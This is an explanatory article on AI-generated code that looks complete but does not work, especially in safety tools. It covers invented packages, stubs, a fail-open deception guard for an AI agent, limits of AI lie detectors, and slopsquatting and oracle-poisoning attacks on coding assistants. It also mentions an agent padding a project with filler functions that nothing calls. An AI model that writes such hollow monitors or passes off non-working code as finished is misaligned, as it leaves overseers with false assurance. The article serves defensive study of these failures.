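# Code That Looks Complete but Does Not Work, and How AI Assistants Should Flag It in Safety Tools

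## Code that looks finished but does not work, and why safety tools hide it

Hollow code is code that looks complete but cannot do its stated job, because an essential part is invented, impossible or empty, or because nothing calls it. AI assistants produce it alongside a lot of working code. Both come with sensible names, tidy comments and a confident explanation, so a reader cannot tell them apart by appearance.

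In most software, people soon notice code that looks finished but does not work. If a payroll program pays nobody, somebody complains at the end of the month. The fault is harder to notice in a safety tool, which is software meant to prevent, detect or stop harm, such as an access check, a vulnerability scanner or a monitor for an AI agent. A working monitor has nothing to report on most days, and on those days a broken one that never reports anything looks the same. This is a silent failure, one that produces the same visible output as correct operation.

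A function is a named piece of code that does one job whenever other code calls it, and its parameters are the settings the caller can pass in. Programmers rarely write every function themselves. They install packages, which are bundles of reusable code, by typing a name, and the computer downloads the package from a registry, a public online collection. The npm registry serves JavaScript. For Python, the Python Packaging User Guide's *Distribution package vs. import package* describes PyPI as the most widely known central source. A package's API (application programming interface) is the set of functions and parameters it offers to other programs.

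Coding agents such as OpenAI Codex and Claude Code now write a lot of code. *The End of Code Review* (2026) defines a coding agent as a large language model that uses tools in a loop to read and write files and run commands and tests until it reaches the goal or a stopping condition. A user can receive a finished program without having read a line of it.

### The four forms

An invented component is a package, function, parameter or command that code uses but that does not exist. Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods*, describe a model that gave `CountVectorizer`, a real word-counting tool, a `punctuation_pattern` setting that the tool does not have. Whole packages can also be invented. Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, asked the model MiniMax-M3 how to clean user-supplied web content with `@secure-io/sanitize`,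 an npm package that did not exist. The model attributed it to Microsoft, gave an install command and documented its options. Cleaning user input is a security task, and anyone could have registered that name and published their own code under it.

An impossible component is a part specified to do something that no program, or no known method, can do. Its packages may all be real and its code may run without errors, because the code does something simpler than its name describes. For example, a function called `detect_all_deception` might just search a message for the word "secretly". Dasu and colleagues found that 43% of the hallucinated answers they collected from 17 open-weight models were of this general kind, in which the code would compile and run and only a comment, a name or the surrounding explanation was false.

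A stub is a function whose body is empty, returns a fixed value or only marks where the real logic should go. Mahmud, Tasnim and colleagues (2026) used a similar working definition in *Décalage* to study small language models, and also counted functions that only print something or contain wording such as "in a real implementation". The patterns listed in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) include `pass`, which is Python for "do nothing", and `raise NotImplementedError`, which produces an error. The choice between them matters a lot in a safety tool, because `pass` lets the program carry on, while `raise NotImplementedError` stops it the first time the stub is called, unless other code suppresses the error.

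The last form is code that nothing calls. *Is This Code Mine?* (2026), a study of student projects built with AI agents, describes an agent that proposed a script to generate filler functions, then scaled it up from 1,500 to 4,000 functions per file without noting that the application would never use them. In another project, the agent warned the student that padding the code to reach 100,000 lines would be "artificial inflation". The equivalent in a safety tool is a permission check that the login page never calls. The check itself is correct, so a reviewer who reads it will find nothing wrong.

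### Bugs, security holes and honest drafts

An ordinary bug is a mistake in code whose parts all exist. Dasu and colleagues distinguish such bugs from code that only looks complete by asking whether a perfect debugger could fix the code without changing what it depends on. A sorting routine with a wrong boundary has an ordinary bug, because its method is real and correcting one condition fixes it. Code that imports `torchtext.secure_tokenizers`, a module that does not exist, fails the test because it cannot work until someone replaces the import.

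The test suits invented and impossible components, but it suits the other two forms less well. Connecting an uncalled permission check may take a single line, which sounds like a bug fix, yet the tool protects nothing until someone adds that line. The tool is hollow because what it does falls short of its stated job, however easy the repair.

Working code with a security hole is different from hollow code. A login page that checks passwords correctly but allows unlimited guesses is insecure, though it still does its job. If the password check accepts every password, the page is hollow because it doesn't do the job at all.

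The same empty function can appear in an unfinished draft without misleading anyone. If the file marks it as unwritten and the assistant tells the user so, nobody will depend on it. Hollow code is code that looks complete but does not work, so an assistant can turn it into a draft by telling the user, without being asked, which parts are missing, untested or impossible.

### The dispute over "code hallucination"

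The closest research term for code that looks finished but does not work is "code hallucination", but researchers disagree on what it covers. *Hallucination in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2025), an automotive case study, reports that no taxonomy is generally accepted and describes one broad enough to include security vulnerabilities and poorly structured code. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) surveys five schemes, which classify hallucinations by criteria as different as conflict with the request, type of defect and run-time error.

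Definitions of code hallucination differ mainly on whether ordinary mistakes count. Tian and colleagues, as reported by Miranda-Pena and colleagues, include plausible code that cannot run or does not meet its requirements. A thesis from the same year, *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026), uses much the same definition. Under this definition, a sorting routine with a wrong boundary is a hallucination. Miranda-Pena and colleagues depart from it, reserving the word for code that would work if the imagined functions or arguments existed, and they compare a syntax error to a grammatical slip. *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) also defines hallucination more narrowly, by its reliance on fabricated, non-existent or unsupported elements, but its categories include code that violates the functional requirements.

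Percentages under the broad definition cannot be compared with percentages under the narrow one, and neither measures how common hollow code is. The broad definition includes bugs, while the narrow one leaves out stubs because they contain nothing invented. Miranda-Pena and colleagues count imaginary features by looking for four kinds of Python error, so their figures exclude any function that runs without error but does nothing.

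### Three meanings of "impossible"

An assistant might write a function `harm(program, input)` and describe it as deciding, for every program, whether running it will ever harm a human, but no function can do this. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) proves the impossibility from an older result of Alan Turing and Alonzo Church, that no general procedure can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. For any program T, we can build a new program that runs T in isolation and then does something harmful if T stops. The new program does harm exactly when T stops, so a correct `harm` function would tell us, for every T, whether T stops, which is impossible.

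Rice's theorem extends the point to program behaviour in general. If some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, no procedure can decide correctly, for every program, whether the program has it. Two such properties are "never leaks a secret" and "always obeys the shutdown command".

*Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) explains that the lack of a single procedure for sorting every program does not rule out proving that a particular program is safe, and verified software relies on such proofs. The proof still needs a sound verifier and an adequate definition of "safe". Alfonseca and colleagues are more pessimistic and hold that verification works only for highly restricted programs and is no use against a superintelligence. They may be right about superintelligence, but most safety tools have a more modest goal.

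*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) shows that no checker can correctly decide whether every program is safe. For example, suppose a program must not open a certain safe, but will do so as soon as it finds the answer to a puzzle. It obeys the rule only if the puzzle cannot be solved. Seeing the safe open proves a violation, but even a thousand steps without one don't show whether the next step will open it. Pérez-Acle compares this to a smoke alarm, which is conclusive only when it sounds. If programs have a time limit, a checker can decide by running each one for that long, though some programs take nearly the whole limit to check. Simulations on 2.2 million random programs also suggest that the difficulty comes more from adversarial programs than from typical ones. A scanner can therefore catch many harmful programs, or refuse any program it cannot clear,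 but an assistant that promises a correct yes or no for every program is promising something impossible.

Nobody knows how to build a detector that never misses deception by an AI model, though no theorem rules one out. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) tested four lie detectors on 13 models that the researchers had trained to conceal a hidden behaviour. The researchers first checked the models' written reasoning to confirm that the models held the beliefs they denied. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, on which random guessing scores 0.5. The three detectors that read a model's internal activations or output probabilities scored between 0.50 and 0.65. A judge that read the model's reasoning scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had selected models whose beliefs were readable there.

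Results look no better at stricter thresholds. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) set six detectors to flag only 1% of honest answers, and no detector caught more than 47% of the lies on any of four models. It is also hard to show that a detector works at all, because researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest, as Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. A function called `never_misses_a_lie` therefore claims an ability that no one has and that no one could currently verify. Research may overcome these limits, but not the one set by Rice's theorem.

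The third meaning is **unavailable here**. The task is routine elsewhere, but this setting lacks something the code needs. For example, a coding agent may write a correct script to cut off another agent's cloud access when it has no credentials for the cloud account, or an overheating alarm for a machine with no temperature sensor. The code cannot work until someone supplies what is missing, and the agent cannot properly test it before then.

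Dasu and colleagues make a related distinction between "absolute" impossibilities, which hold in every language and at all times, and "relative" ones, which hold now but could later cease to. Their relative class includes both unsolved research problems and packages that nobody has published. A user deciding what to do next needs to know which of these they face, because a research problem may take years to solve, while a different package may be enough to replace a missing one.

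### A shutdown guard that guards nothing

The following invented example is meant to check each message from an AI agent and shut the agent down if the message is deceptive. The package name `agent_truth_monitor` is made up, and the example assumes that no real package has that name.

```python
def stop_agent(agent):
    """Shut the agent down immediately."""
    pass

def guard(agent, message):
    """Stop the agent if it tries to deceive us."""
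    try:
        from agent_truth_monitor import DeceptionOracle
        oracle = DeceptionOracle(sensitivity="maximum")
        if oracle.is_deceptive(message):  # never misses a lie
            stop_agent(agent)
            return "STOPPED"
        return "SAFE"
    except Exception:
        return "SAFE"
```

Suppose the agent has deleted the backups and sends the message "All backups are intact." The program calls `guard`, and Python starts running the code in the `try` block, which it will leave for `except` if an error occurs. The first line of the block refers to `agent_truth_monitor`. Python cannot find it and raises an error. Control jumps to `except Exception`, and the guard returns "SAFE" without running the deception check. The same thing happens for every message the agent sends.

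The missing package causes a silent failure because the import is inside the `try` block and the `except` clause catches `Exception`. If the import were at the top of the file, the program would have crashed on starting and somebody would have noticed. The Python documentation's *Errors and Exceptions* describes `Exception` as a wildcard that catches almost everything, and advises programmers to name the errors they expect and let the rest through. Answering "SAFE" after an error is a weakness called "failing open". MITRE's *CWE-636*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, applies the term to a product that falls back to a less secure state when something goes wrong, and warns that administrators are left with "a false sense of security".

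Fixing the import would not make the guard work. If an attacker registered the missing package's name, a trick known as slopsquatting, the attacker's code would run inside the safety tool. If a well-meaning developer published a real package under that name, its check would still miss some lies, because no known method catches them all. When the check caught one, `guard` would call `stop_agent`, which does nothing, and then return "STOPPED". The log would record a shutdown while the agent kept working. The example has three of the four forms of hollow code, and would have the fourth if the agent's main program never called `guard`.

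### What thirty quiet days prove

An operator who installs this guard and sees only "SAFE" for a month may feel reassured. A little arithmetic shows how weak that evidence is. Assume a 1% chance of an incident each day, independent of other days, and a working guard that detects 90% of incidents and raises no false alarms. On a given day the working guard raises an alarm with probability 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009, so it stays silent with probability 0.991. Over 30 days:

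- probability of silence from a working guard: 0.991³⁰ ≈ 0.76
- probability of silence from a hollow guard: 1
- ratio: 1 ÷ 0.76 ≈ 1.3

Thirty silent days therefore favour "hollow" over "working" by about 1.3 to 1. For an operator who began at even odds, the chance that the guard is hollow rises only slightly, from 50% to roughly 57%.

If we plant one test incident, a working guard misses it 10% of the time and a hollow guard misses it every time. Silence is therefore 10 times as likely if the guard is hollow, which raises a 50% probability that it is hollow to about 91%. Without the test, it would take about 255 silent days to get equally strong evidence. The wait is longer if incidents are rarer. At a one-in-a-thousand chance of an incident per day, a silent month yields a likelihood ratio of only 1.03 to 1.

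Operators may not expect it, but a monitor that never raises an alarm deserves more suspicion than one that sometimes raises a false one. If a working guard also raised a false alarm on 5% of days, a month of complete silence would favour "hollow" by about 6 to 1.

The planted incident has to go through the same code path as a real one. A test that calls `guard` directly won't show whether the agent's main program ever calls it. The tester also has to check that the agent stopped, rather than just look for the word "STOPPED", because a guard can output that word even if its shutdown function is empty.

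## Counting packages that do not exist

Invented packages are the easiest form of hollow code to count, because registries are public and a program can look up every name a model gives. Researchers have checked hundreds of thousands of AI answers this way. Reported rates range from well under 1% to more than 60%, and a lot of that spread comes from differences in the models, prompts and counting methods.

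### How the experiments work

The researchers give a model a large set of programming requests, extract the package names from its answers and look up each name in the registry. If a name is not there, they count it as invented.

They can then calculate the share of package mentions that are invented, counting each time the model names a package as one mention, and the share of generations (answers) that contain at least one invented package. These two rates can rank models differently. Suppose model A answers 100 requests, names one package in each answer and invents four of them. Both of its rates are 4%. Model B declines 50 of the requests, names one package in each of its other 50 answers and invents three. It does worse than A on mentions, at 6%, but better on generations, at 3%.

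The requests also affect the result. *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024) took half of its requests from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers ask each other questions, and used a language model to write the other half from descriptions of popular packages. *Importing Phantoms* (Krishna, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025) combined seven phrasings with 13 tasks, some obscure, such as drawing a schematic on a Tektronix 4051, a computer from the 1970s. The share of responses containing an invented package ranged from 0.22% to 46.15% across 11 models and three programming languages. Because the tasks were few and sometimes odd, these figures are better for comparing models than for estimating how often an ordinary programmer would encounter an invented package.

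Package names are hard to extract from code because an `import` line names a module, and the package that supplies the module may have a different name. Python programmers write `import google.protobuf` but install the package as `protobuf`. A researcher who treats every import line as a package name will count some correct imports as invented packages. Spracklen and colleagues therefore collected names in three ways. They searched the answers for install commands, which appeared in only 7% of the output. They also showed each model its own code and asked which packages the code needed. Finally, they gave the model the original request again and asked which packages the task required. Users might ask the same questions when a program reports a missing package.

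The registry lookup can also wrongly count Python's built-in modules, such as `os` and `math`, as invented, because they come with Python and do not appear on PyPI. Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, asked eight small models to recommend packages and found that this error raised the measured rate of invented Python packages by up to 9.4 percentage points.

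### The 2024 baseline

Spracklen and colleagues tested three commercial GPT models from OpenAI and 13 open models, which anyone can download and run. The models produced 576,000 code samples in Python and JavaScript. The researchers asked about packages twice for every sample, which yielded 2.23 million package mentions. Of these, 440,445 (19.7%) were of packages that do not exist. The rate was 5.2% for the commercial models and 21.7% for the open ones. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, at 3.59%.

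All of these percentages are shares of package mentions, so the study does not show that a fifth of the 576,000 programs contained an invented package. Secondary accounts often confuse programs with package mentions.

The invented mentions included 205,474 different names. To test whether the names were random errors, the researchers took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. The same name came back all ten times in 43% of cases and never in 39%. A large share of the inventions are therefore errors that a particular model makes repeatedly. The models mostly invented different names from one another, and 81% of the names came from only one of the 16 models.

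Only 13.4% of the invented Python names were near misses, within two characters of a real package name. Some may have come from confusion between languages, since 8.7% were the names of real JavaScript packages. Only 0.17% were the names of packages that had once existed on PyPI and later disappeared.

The researchers gave four models a mixture of real and invented names and asked whether each was a valid Python package. Three of the four were right more than 75% of the time, including on names they had generated themselves. The fourth, CodeLlama, tended to classify every name as valid. An assistant might therefore be able to warn its user, because a model that recommends a nonexistent package can often identify it as nonexistent when asked.

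### The same requests in 2026

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same requests to five newer models in April 2026 and collected 199,840 generations. The current version of the paper, from November 2026, reports that the models invented between 3.63% and 5.02% of the packages they mentioned.

| Model | Invented share of mentions | Share of all generations with an invented package | Refused or gave no usable code | Share of answered generations with an invented package |
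|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% | 1.27% | 2.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% | 18.77% | 3.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% | 8.11% | 3.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% | 1.97% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% | 31.51% | 3.1% |

GPT-5.4-mini has the worst rate in the first column, the share of mentions, and the best in the second, the share of generations. It refused or returned no usable code for 31.5% of the requests. These empty answers cannot contain an invented package, so they lower the share of generations without changing the share of mentions. The last column corrects for this by dividing the second column by the share of requests that each model answered, which moves GPT-5.4-mini to the middle. It still does better there than Sonnet or Gemini because it names fewer packages per answer, roughly 0.7 against about one, and so has fewer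 chances to invent one.

The two rates can also rank models differently when one model tends to put several invented packages in the same response. In *PackMonitor*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that CodeLlama invented 6.27% of the packages it named and Llama 3 invented 4.93%. Yet 6.40% of Llama 3's responses contained an invented package, compared with 2.70% of CodeLlama's. CodeLlama's 63 invented names appeared in 27 of its 1,000 responses, while Llama 3's 80 appeared in 64.

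For someone asking an assistant to write a security tool, the share of generations with at least one nonexistent package is the more useful rate, because one such package can stop the tool from working. It needs to be read alongside the refusal rate, since a model could otherwise improve its score by answering less often.

Churilov concludes that the newer models are about level with the best commercial models of 2024. This may be right, but the comparison is loose. Churilov took package names only from install commands and import lines, whereas Spracklen and colleagues also asked the models to list packages. The requests have been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have seen them in training, which would lower their rates of invented packages. Churilov also ran GPT-5.4-mini at its minimal reasoning setting to save money.

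In 2024 the models did worse in JavaScript than in Python, at 21.3% against 15.8%, but in 2026 all five did worse in Python, by 2.3 to 3.5 percentage points. The change in extraction might also help explain this reversal. Churilov suggests that Python's naming habits are less regular and leave more ways to build a plausible wrong name, but did not test this.

DeepSeek V3.2, an open model, invents packages at a rate within the range of commercial models, but small open models still lag behind. Djire and colleagues tested eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. On average across four programming languages, 29.7% of these models' package mentions were invented. The highest rate was 63.1%, from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model writing Rust. People run models of this size on their own computers, sometimes to keep code confidential.

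All these figures come from models that answered without looking anything up. A coding agent that can search the registry, or run the install command and read the error, could notice the problem and choose another package. Churilov left such agents out of the study and notes that retrieval could eliminate invented package names.

### Why Churilov's figures fell

Earlier versions of Churilov's paper gave higher figures, 4.62% to 6.10% of mentions, because they used a different counting method on the same model answers.

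The earlier versions compared names with package lists from 2025, which were out of date by the time the models ran. They also counted some correct import lines as invented packages, the `google.protobuf` problem described above. For the new version, Churilov queried the live registries by two methods in two rounds at least 12 hours apart, and counted a name as absent only if every check agreed. If a package did exist, its creation date showed whether it already existed when the model named it.

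For Claude Haiku 4.5, the corrections reduced the count of invented mentions from 1,394 to 1,098. Of the mentions removed, 189 were import names of real packages, 51 referred to packages that had existed all along, 44 were strings that no registry would accept as a name, and 12 dropped out for smaller reasons. The rates of the other four models also fell by about a fifth. The earlier count included no built-in modules, so the error that Djire and colleagues describe depends on how researchers collect the names.

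The number of names that all five models invented also fell, from 127 to 104. The old figure was wrong even by the original method, which gives 139 on the stored data. Most of the names no longer counted had come from correct import lines.

These 104 names are under 5% of the 2,282 different names that the five models invented, but they account for 2,699 of the 6,363 invented mentions, or 42%. More than half of the 104 are one character away from a real package name. Churilov suggests that the models learned these names from the same tutorials and forum posts, where people often refer to packages informally. If so, a company that retrains its own model will not fix the problem in other companies' models.

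### Slopsquatting

Installing an invented package normally fails with an error because the package does not exist. In slopsquatting, an attacker gives a popular model ordinary programming requests, notes which packages it invents and publishes malicious code under one of the names. Anyone with an email address can publish on PyPI or npm, and neither registry reviews first uploads. When the model later suggests the same name to a programmer or a coding agent, the install command succeeds and the attacker's code runs on the victim's computer.

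An invented package can be worse than a tool that simply doesn't work. Krishna and colleagues describe a model that is asked for safe password storage and imports a password-hashing package that doesn't exist. An attacker could publish a package under that name that hashes passwords properly but also sends a copy of each one elsewhere. The user would test the tool, see it work and have no reason to suspect anything.

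The security researcher Lanyado tested the idea in 2024 by publishing a harmless package under a name that models had invented. According to Spracklen and colleagues, people downloaded the package and other projects came to depend on it. The dependencies are stronger evidence than the downloads, because automated scanners and mirrors also download new packages. Lanyado estimated that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 invented packages at rates of 24.2% and 22.2%, but Spracklen and colleagues measured much lower rates of 5.76% and 4.05%.

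Churilov's registry checks give some idea of how often attackers register invented names, which a successful demonstration does not show. Of the 2,282 names that were unregistered when the models invented them, 25 (1.1%) had appeared in a registry about six months later. One of the 25 carried malware, and npm removed it. Two were empty, and the publisher of one called it a name reservation. The other 22 contained files that Churilov did not inspect, and they could be attacks, honest projects or the work of other researchers. Attackers therefore took between 0.04% and 1% of the names in that time.

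An accident made it possible to test whether publishing such names attracts attackers. Churilov had meant to share the list of names common to all five models only with PyPI's security team and Socket, a security company. On 30 April 2026, a day after sending it to them, Churilov mistakenly put the list in a public repository, where it stayed until November. Over that period, people registered one of the 104 exposed names and 24 of the 2,178 others, about 1% of each group. A closer comparison matched 87 of the exposed names with 101 unexposed names of similar length and frequency that exactly four of the five models had invented. People registered two of the unexposed names and none of the exposed ones.

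The closer comparison makes an increase of more than 2.5 percentage points unlikely. But the list was hardly advertised, and the archived copy had 20 downloads. A list that circulated among criminals could have a different effect, so this is weak evidence that publishing invented names is safe.

Churilov also found that the models suggest at least 23 package names that had hosted malware in the past. The malware came before the models' answers, so it is not evidence that attackers were following these five models. Some may be ordinary typosquats, malicious packages whose names resemble popular ones. Churilov calls these names natural targets for slopsquatting, but that seems too strong for 13 of them, because npm has put its own placeholder packages under those names, and Socket judged a placeholder of this kind impossible to exploit. PyPI has removed the packages under the other ten names.

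Registry rules protect some of the invented names too. Four of the 104 begin with `@ember/`, a prefix that only the Ember project can publish under. Socket thought an attacker could register 12 of the 18 npm names on the earlier list. PyPI's team said its rules left 41 names open to registration but didn't say which.

Slopsquatting is therefore easy but, on this evidence, uncommon. Most users who receive an invented package name are more likely to end up with a tool that does not work than with a malicious package.

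### Fixes that change what the model writes

Several teams have tried to stop models from writing invented package names. The most direct method blocks these names as the model writes. A language model produces text in short pieces called tokens, and it scores every possible next token before choosing one. PackMonitor, built by Liu and colleagues, detects the command `pip install` in the output, then checks each candidate token against a list of 706,618 PyPI packages. If no package name on the list begins with the partial name plus that token, the tool sets the token's probability to zero. The model can end the name only when it matches a complete name on the list.

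The model then cannot invent a name, and the rate fell to 0% for all five models tested. Answers took between 1.07 and 1.28 times as long, and scores on a coding test did not change. The guarantee covers only install commands in chat answers, not import lines, configuration files or the work of coding agents. It also ensures only that the package exists. A model that was about to invent a deception detector will instead give a real package whose name starts the same way. That package may have nothing to do with deception, so the user could install it without errors and still have a tool that does not work.

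Retrieval searches a database for real packages related to the request and adds them to the prompt before the model answers. In the comparison of seven methods by Djire and colleagues, it gave the lowest average rate, 18.1%, down from 29.7%. For nearly every model, it lowered the rate or left it unchanged in Python, Ruby and Rust. In JavaScript, it raised the rate for seven of the eight models, and the average increase across all eight was 12.7 percentage points. The researchers suspect that the JavaScript database or the search settings caused this. Asking the model to check and revise its own list lowered the overall average to 25.6%, as did making it always choose the most likely token. One of the more elaborate methods, which compares the model's early and late layers, raised the average to 38.0%.

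Other fixes change the model itself. Spracklen and colleagues retrained two open models on answers with the invented package names removed. DeepSeek Coder's rate of invented names fell from 16.14% to 2.66%, but its score on a coding test also fell, from 51.4% to 25.3%.

More recent methods are designed to do less damage. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing*, developed BOUND, which identifies the parts of a model that most influence its preference for invented package names over real ones. It then trains a small add-on for those parts only, rewarding real names, penalising invented ones and discouraging changes to the model's other behaviour. On prompts chosen because they often produced invented names, the average rate of such names across three models fell from 44.2% to 15.3%. When the models wrote whole programs,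 inventions fell by only 12.8% in relative terms, which suggests that a model trained to recommend real packages does not necessarily use them in its code.

In the same experiments, two rival methods cut Llama 3.1's rate of invented packages in install commands to 0%, but only by damaging the model so badly that it hardly recommended any real packages either. Both methods would look perfect if judged by that rate alone, as would a monitor that never runs if judged only by its false alarms.

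In *LLM Ghostbusters*, Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues (2026) used a form of unlearning to train models to stop inventing package names. The model answers a set of requests, and a program looks up each package name on PyPI. Training then makes the invented names less likely and the real ones more likely, while holding the rest of the text steady. When a request no longer produces invented names, the model rewords it and the cycle repeats. The rate of invented names fell from 21.23% to 2.56% on a model with 7 billion parameters, with no loss on coding tests. On a model with 16 billion, it fell from 27.75% to 6.13%, but the average coding score dropped from 77.4% to 73.2%.

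These are good results from a small test. The researchers trained on 20 requests and tested on 40 more, two rewordings of each original. The test shows that the model had not just memorised the wording, but it is little evidence of how the model would handle requests for different kinds of software.

| Fix | Tested by | Models | Invented share of mentions, before and after | Main cost or limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
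| Blocking names during writing (PackMonitor) | Liu and colleagues | Five, up to 8 billion parameters | 3.25–8.39% → 0% | Covers only `pip install` commands |
| Retrieval | Djire and colleagues | Eight, up to 8 billion | 29.7% → 18.1% | Worse in JavaScript for seven models |
| Retraining on real names | Spracklen and colleagues | DeepSeek Coder | 16.14% → 2.66% | Coding score halved |
| Model editing (BOUND) | Liu and colleagues | Three, up to 8 billion | 44.2% → 15.3% | Small effect on whole programs |
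| Unlearning | Spracklen and colleagues | Two, 7 and 16 billion | 21.23% → 2.56%; 27.75% → 6.13% | Forty test prompts; some loss of coding skill on the larger model |

The rows are not a ranking, because each team used different requests and some chose requests especially likely to cause trouble. All the models are also small and open. Most of these fixes need access to the model's internal scores or parameters, so customers of a commercial assistant would have to rely on the company that runs it to apply them.

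### Why it is not enough that a package exists

Users and coding agents can look up each package in the registry themselves before they install it. This check would have exposed the missing package in the shutdown guard described earlier, where the program hid the import error and reported "SAFE".

The check is much weaker against an attacker. While a name is unregistered, the lookup fails and warns the user, but the install command would have failed anyway. Once an attacker registers the name, the lookup finds a package and reports no problem, even though installing it is now dangerous. Spracklen and colleagues raised this objection in 2024, and it applies to any list that adds new packages automatically.

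Several of the fixes above have the same weakness. PackMonitor will allow a malicious package if its name is on the list. Unlearning could make matters worse, a problem known as oracle poisoning. Churilov explains that the training program relies on the registry to determine which names are real. If an attacker has already registered an invented name, the program labels it as real, and training makes the model more likely to recommend it. Churilov's registration figures suggest that this would affect about 1% of the names after six months.

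Krishna and colleagues propose checking package names against a list frozen at the model's training cutoff. The model cannot have learned about a package registered after that date, so if it names one, it probably invented the name and somebody else claimed it. The frozen list catches these packages, which an ordinary lookup lets through because they now exist. It also flags legitimate new packages that an agent has found by searching the web, and it misses malware that was already in the registry before the cutoff.

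This advice conflicts with PackMonitor's recommendation to refresh the package list regularly so that the model can suggest new software. Each refresh would also add any invented names that attackers had registered since the last one. Using a list of reviewed packages, which PackMonitor supports, avoids the conflict, but someone has to keep reviewing packages. This work is manageable for a safety tool, which usually needs only a handful of them.

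## Counting invented functions and empty function bodies

A program that uses only real packages can still call a function that none of them contains, or define a function that does nothing. These faults are harder to count than nonexistent packages, because no single registry lists every function and parameter, and an empty function may never cause an error. Researchers have to run the code, compare it with a library's documentation or search it for telltale patterns, and each method misses some cases.

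### Functions and parameters that do not exist

Miranda-Pena and colleagues gave six models problems from three benchmarks (standard test sets) and ran the Python code the models wrote. They report that 8.1% to 40% of responses used library features that do not exist.

Their own tables suggest lower rates. For the three small open models, between 5.4% and 22.2% of responses contained an invented feature. The 8.1% figure matches GPT-4's result on the DS-1000 benchmark, but that result is a share of failed programs. About 23% of GPT-4's programs failed, so invented features would have affected roughly 2% of its responses. In a hand-checked sample, vague requests rather than model errors accounted for 37% of the apparent inventions on one benchmark and 34% on another.

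The models are also old. The commercial ones were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3, and the open ones had at most 8 billion parameters.

*LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on three scientific Python libraries, PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy. In one task, the model had to fill in a missing function call in real code, given a description of the function and the library's version number. In the other, it had to name a function from its description. The researchers checked each answer against a record of the functions in every library version they tracked. The table gives the share of answers that appeared in none of those versions, as a range across the three libraries.

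| Model | Filling in a call in real code | Naming a function from its description |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5–3.7% | 1.5–6.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.5–4.8% | 1.8–5.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.0–11.8% | 1.3–9.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.6–11.3% | 8.1–28.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 6.2–15.6% | 8.1–29.3% |

These figures cover only functions that changed between versions, which are the hard cases, so the rates for ordinary code are probably lower. The models also had to answer without tools or prior reasoning. A coding agent that runs its code would get an error for most invented functions and could try again.

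Invented parameters follow a similar pattern. When GPT-5.5 wrote calls in real code, 2.4% to 5.0% of the parameters it used had never belonged to the function. When it listed all of a function's parameters from memory, the rate was 6.1% to 16.2%, although some of the parameters counted as invented may be valid, because some functions accept parameters that their definitions do not list.

GPT-5.5 chose a real but wrong function in 5.1% to 13.0% of cases, more often than it invented one. Some of these choices may be acceptable alternatives, since the scoring required an exact match. The others are more worrying than invented functions, because the program may run and give the wrong result without an error. Cipollone and colleagues point out that such code gives an agent no reason to look anything up.

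### What static analysis can catch

Programmers already use static analysis tools, such as Mypy and Pyright, to find mistakes in Python code without running it. Miranda-Pena and colleagues tested whether these tools also find library features that language models invented. Pyright usually did best, catching from 14% of them (GPT-3.5 on BigCodeBench) to 85% (Claude 3 on DS-1000).

A static checker does well when it can identify an error from the library's description alone. One model tried to create a table with `pd.DataFrame(df, columns=df.columns, suffixes=('_d', '_z'))`. `DataFrame` has no `suffixes` parameter, so a checker with its parameter list can find the mistake.

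Both tools missed a different error, in which a model passed the list `[(3,3),(3,4)]` to `np.random.choice`. This function picks random items from a one-dimensional list, but NumPy treats a list of pairs as two-dimensional. The tools did not catch the mismatch because the descriptions they rely on omit how many dimensions the list may have.

The 85% also overstates how well the tools work, because a checker can flag a faulty program for the wrong reason. The researchers reviewed 600 failures by hand. On DS-1000, Mypy and Pyright together flagged 56.7% of the sample but identified the actual invention in only 37.6%. On the other two benchmarks, they identified it in 4% and 10%. The researchers estimate that even an ideal static checker would catch between 48.5% and 77% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Catching the rest would require information that is not in the code, such as whether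 a column of data is empty or what the user meant by a vague request.

Another model, OpenAI's o3-mini, read each program to judge whether it would run, but it detected only 8% to 29% of the functions that the three commercial models had invented.

Static analysis has a more basic limit for safety tools. A permission check that consists of `return True` is valid code and calls no invented functions, so a checker that compares code with library descriptions will not flag it.

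### Stubs in code from small models

To count stubs, Mahmud and colleagues asked four open models to write C++ from 166 sections of public requirements documents, for software such as a password manager and a police case-management system. The models have 1.5 to 3 billion parameters and can run on a laptop. For each section, a model planned up to five functions, then explained each one in a few steps of reasoning and wrote its code. It did this once with a general prompt, "Write C++ code", and once with a "secure" prompt that also asked for defensive code, input validation and memory safety.

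The secure prompt raised the share of reasoning steps about validation, memory, threats or prevention from 7.1% to 18.1%. The rise was about as large for requirements unrelated to security, which suggests that the models worded their reasoning more cautiously without thinking harder about particular risks. The share of steps that referred to concrete code fell from 46.5% to 38.2%.

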